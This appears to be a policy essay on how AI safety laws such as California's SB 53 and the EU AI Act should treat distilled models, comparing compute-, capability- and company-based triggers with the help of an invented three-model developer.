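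The developers base these claims on data from their own services, including prompts, accounts, payments, network addresses and patterns of use. Anthropic says, for example, that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Such data is better evidence of who collected the text than any comparison of models could be. But it comes from Anthropic and a think tank that favours sanctions, and outsiders can't inspect the logs.

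Logs also record only what a customer received, not which model the customer trained on it or how much that model improved. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the improvement would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled text, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that analysts don't have. Chinese models do relatively well at science and programming and less well at abstract puzzles, which could be because they learned from American models or because their developers concentrated on commercially useful skills.

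If the allegations are true, the company that trains and sells the student should owe the duties for it. The teacher's owner did not agree to the distillation, and it can't test the student, add safeguards to it or take it off the market. EU law similarly places duties on the provider that markets a model.

The student's developer may not know how much compute went into the teacher, but this matters little under the European Commission's method. If the teacher had 1 trillion active parameters, generating all the text in Anthropic's allegation would have taken between 3 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is at most 8% of the European threshold, and the total was split among three companies. A twofold error in the teacher's size would rarely change a student's status.

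Under an inheritance rule, a distilled model's status would depend on its teacher's training compute, which the teacher's owner may keep secret. A law could avoid this problem by referring to a public list instead. The Commission already has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a developer could check whether its teacher was listed without knowing the teacher's training compute.

That works only if the developer knows which model it used. CNAS describes a large market of resellers that hide their customers' identities. Many of these resellers run the open-source programs One-API and New-API, and most of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified use the same kind of software. A developer that bought "GPT-5" answers from one of these APIs might have trained its student on answers from GLM-4.

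A developer should not be able to escape its duties by failing to ask where its training text came from, because the easiest way to comply would then be to buy from the least transparent reseller. A fairer rule would presume that a student is covered if there is good evidence that it was distilled from a covered teacher, and let the developer rebut this with records of its training data or test results that show limited ability. The option to use test results matters for small companies that bought a dataset in good faith.

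The teacher's owner could still have a narrower duty to keep records of suspected distillation and give them to the regulator. Rules on protecting weights do not cover distillation, which does not require stealing the weights. But the owner may not see all the traffic. For example, when customers use a model through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon promises not to share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer.

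### Records that would settle identity

**Weight hashes** are the simplest way to confirm that two model files are the same. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The invented company could give the regulator a hash of Student with its May safety report, without revealing the weights. If an inspector later found a file with a different hash running on the servers, that would show that the report described another model. Meta could have published the hash of Maverick's experimental version beside its leaderboard score, and anyone who downloaded the released model would have seen that its hash did not match.

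A hash cannot show how different two models are. The hashes of Update, of a compressed copy of Student, and of an unrelated model would all look equally unlike Student's. Someone also has to confirm that the model customers are using is the one with the registered hash. Zhang and colleagues mention research on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can provide evidence of which software is running. Without such evidence, an inspector needs access to the servers.

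**Lineage declarations** would list the model that supplied a new model's starting weights and any models that supplied training text, with the approximate share from each. Cursor could have prevented the argument over Composer 2 with one sentence in its launch post. Student's declaration would list fresh starting weights and Teacher as the source of 13% of its training text. Update's declaration would list Student and the compute added since. Declarations take little effort, but a developer can leave things out, and it can only repeat what its suppliers have told it.

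An inspector could use **training logs and checkpoints** to test a declaration. Logs record the data, settings and loss during training, and checkpoints save the weights at points along the way. The inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If the company had sent the regulator hashes of its checkpoints during the run, it could not convincingly invent a history afterwards. The data files would also show how much text Teacher generated and how much of it the company discarded, which determines whether Student's compute total is 1.3 × 10^25 or 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

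Upstage was willing to publish its records, but many companies would not be, because others could learn from the logs how they train their models. **Regulator access** lets an inspector examine the records without publishing them. The inspector could also use detection methods that fail from outside the company. With Teacher's answers and Student's probabilities, the inspector could include Teacher in the list of candidates and check a match against the data files. Access is especially important for Teacher, because outsiders have no product to examine.

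When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions each year, it must consider whether coverage is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The wording does not require that the general public be able to verify coverage, so an independent auditor or a state inspector with access to the logs should be enough. Without such access, coverage under the present definition is hard to verify. A customer could learn from a few days of testing that Update is good at coding, but could not calculate its training compute or discover that Teacher exists.

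## Attaching duties to the developer instead of the model

A customer who can't tell whether a model is Student or Update still knows which company sold it. A law could place its duties on that company, so that less depends on which of the company's models is the frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. California's law already takes this approach in part, but most of its duties still concern only frontier models.

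### The case for a spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against model-based triggers with OpenAI's o1-mini. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but they think it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

Legislators could count more kinds of compute, but each addition raises new questions. If a training run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, does the repeated stretch count twice? Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a better network design, which its developer then uses to train a new model with far less compute. Legislators would have to decide whether the design's origin makes the new model covered too. States might answer such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another.

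A trigger based on dangerous abilities would have another flaw, because a developer could avoid duties by not looking for them.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a highly autonomous model with no dangerous biological knowledge, used alongside a weaker model that has some. The invented company has a similar combination in Update's coding ability and Teacher's knowledge of biology, and assessing the two models separately could miss what they can do together.

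Proponents of attaching duties to the developer use banking as their main analogy. American law regulates medicines product by product, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but it regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At the rough price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, training Teacher cost $300 million, while Student and Update together cost about $17 million, including the cost of Teacher's text. The invented company would therefore reach $1 billion only if salaries, experiments and failed runs made up the rest. A law could instead count only spending on compute.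 Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law, so training Teacher would be enough to cover the invented company.

A covered company might then have to disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or substantial added risk of severe harm. The invented company would report on Teacher's abilities in biology early in the year and Update's in coding in the autumn. It would not have to decide whether Update was a new model or Student a frontier one. It would still have to judge which gains were "substantial", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such measurement problems remain.

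They would also keep some rules about models. Every publicly available model would need an up-to-date model spec, a document describing how it should behave, although one spec could cover several models. They are open to a separate trigger for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, but advise caution because experts disagree about how to recognise such abilities.

### What California asks of the company

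Under California's law, as recorded in AGORA, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. The invented company therefore qualified when it began training Teacher, before it had sold anything. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025). They also narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold.

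| Duty | Who owes it | Models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of in-house risks | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
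| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Any foundation model |

A large developer owes all six duties, but five of them concern only its frontier models. Under the narrow reading of "preceding foundation model", Teacher is the invented company's only frontier model. The company could then sell Student in May without a transparency report, even though the law had covered the company since Teacher's training began. The framework's section on protecting unreleased weights would not have to mention Student or Update, because the law defines a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model".

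Whistleblower protection is wider. It covers safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which can come from any foundation model. This law would protect an employee who gave such a warning about Student, but only because the company had also trained the larger Teacher.

The legislature could use the same wording for transparency reports. If it required frontier developers to report on their foundation models, the law would cover Student and Update without anyone counting Teacher's compute. It would also cover the 1-billion-parameter phone model, so legislators would probably want to add a capability floor.

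The revenue test can also take effect too late. Suppose Student is the company's first product and earns $900 million between May and December. The company becomes a large developer only in the following January. During the year it trained Teacher and released both smaller models, it would not have to publish a framework or send the state summaries of in-house risk. It also would not face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation but apply only to large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would avoid this delay because it includes planned spending.

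### Small, split and wealthy companies

Revenue, spending and training compute pick out different companies. The table compares California's law with the $1 billion spending trigger.

| Company | California's law | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that spends $20 million distilling a rival's model | Not covered, on the narrow reading | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year and trains a model like Teacher | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
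| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue that fine-tunes someone else's model, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Disputed | Not covered |
| Company that spends $1.5 billion a year on models below 10^26 operations | Not covered | Covered |

The start-up is the hardest case for a company-based law, because its model could be as capable as Student. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the risk of evasion. They reply that the leading companies will still create risks, such as deception by the most advanced agents, so a law aimed at those companies will be needed anyway. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier.

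A second company-based law could cover a few such companies, but if there were many, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap in SB 53, noting that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require new legislation. The EU's compute presumption has no minimum company size, so it would cover the start-up if its model's total training compute passed 10^25 FLOP.

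The company with $1.5 billion to spend raises the opposite problem, because it may be covered even though its models are mediocre. Covering it by mistake does less harm than missing a dangerous model. It can afford the paperwork, and its regular disclosures will be short if it finds nothing alarming. Revenue is a worse guide than spending because it may have nothing to do with AI. As computing gets cheaper, a supermarket chain could train a model with 10^26 operations and qualify as a large frontier developer under California law while being years behind the leaders.

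*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives an example similar to the retailer. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If it fine-tuned one for customer service, and the compute Alibaba had used counted toward the threshold, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer. If that compute did not count, companies such as Cursor could sell products close to the frontier without having any duties under the law. Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

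The statute may already exclude Airbnb. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that the company must have used that much itself. The same reading would exclude Cursor unless its own training passed 10^26 operations.

Open weights also limit what a company-based law can do after a release. If the invented company published Student's weights, another company could make Update for about $4 million and fall below both triggers. The invented company would have to disclose its decision to publish if the release posed a substantial added risk, but it could not recall the copies.

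California's wording leaves a gap when a developer has subsidiaries. Suppose the invented company puts Teacher in one subsidiary and Student in another. The law combines affiliates' revenues but not their training. Teacher's subsidiary therefore counts as a large developer even if it has no revenue of its own. On the narrow reading, Student's subsidiary has never trained a frontier model, so it is not a frontier developer and need not protect whistleblowers under this law.

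Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks elsewhere. Courts can look past a company's separate legal form to its owners, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as a group. A sham division would also be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier.

These remedies work less well against a genuine sale. If the company sold Student's business to independent investors, it would lose that business's revenue. Teacher's owner could then fall below $500 million and stop being a large developer the following year, even though Teacher was as dangerous as before.

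### Whether compute is still the better trigger

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones "at present", as long as legislators combined them with other tests. They argued that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary widely. They considered compute hard to fake and still informative about reasoning models, since the model with more training tends to do better when two models use the same amount of compute to answer.

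In a paper published three months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the companies at the frontier, and their budgets, change more slowly than the models do, so legislators can follow them more easily and will need to update the law less often. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 on less than 10^26 FLOP support their doubts about compute. But spending isn't a precise measure of danger, because a large budget shows that a company could build a dangerous model, not that it has built one.

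Spending is also harder to check than revenue. Many companies publish their total revenue, but a regulator would need accounting rules to decide, for example, how much of a cloud engineer's salary counts as AI research.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest dividing the duties among related models. If a rule would produce near-identical paperwork for similar models, the law could apply it to only one of them. Rules meant to prevent a particular use or harm may have to cover distilled models too to be effective. For the invented family, one description of the company's security practices could cover all three models, but a rule on hacking safeguards would have to apply to Update directly.

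Newer proposals also focus on companies. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for state safety standards that "all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include the start-up with the distilled model, but also thousands of companies with harmless products, so a bill would probably need different levels of duty.

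### Keeping the definitions current

California reviews its definitions yearly but has no quick way to change them. The California Department of Technology must consider whether "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced companies and whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier. It accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports listed the first report as due by 1 January 2027 and not yet filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

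Before the comment period closed, Curl suggested that the department may need to count a teacher's compute toward its student's total. Counting it would affect whether Student needs a report, and would also matter for companies that distill a rival's model. It would matter less for the invented company's status, because training Teacher already makes the company a frontier developer.

The department can recommend counting teachers' compute, but the change would require a new statute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the department's annual recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so its advice could change if Congress passes the FRONTIER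 Act.

Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult companies, write a definition based on the abilities most relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Sexton also favours a federal definition that draws on the center's expertise, and wants states to align their rules until Congress acts. Under such a definition, Student would qualify if it was dangerous enough, however much compute the company had used.

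But under such a definition, a company could not know in advance whether the law would cover its next model. The center now relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it would also need a right of access to test a model like Teacher.

An agency that updates a definition also needs clear legal authority. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how US export controls in the 1990s defined supercomputers by their theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, so the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed change and answer public comments, which can take several months to several years, though Congress can shorten the process.

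After a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The paper therefore advises Congress to explicitly authorize an agency to define and update the term. The scope of that power matters for distilled models because an agency that can change only the compute figure might not be able to add a capability test.

Companies and legislators may worry that an agency with wider powers would regulate ordinary chatbots. To address this, Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause that states in the law how far the agency's updates may go. In their example, updates could cover only models that are "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or that substantially increase a named risk. Update would qualify under the first part if it was the best coding model yet, while Student would have to qualify under the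 second. They also recommend that the agency hold reviews at predictable intervals and have enough staff and expertise to make urgent changes between reviews. A regulator could exempt a model that had been in use for months without adding to a particular risk.

Another option is to define frontier models by how little regulators know about them. American chemicals law similarly has the Environmental Protection Agency keep a list of known substances and counts any others as new. A model would leave the frontier class once regulators understood its abilities and risks. Student might leave early if regulators had already studied Teacher and found nothing unexpected in Student's own tests, but Update's gain in coding would be a reason to return it to the class. Regulators would still need a procedure for deciding when they knew enough.
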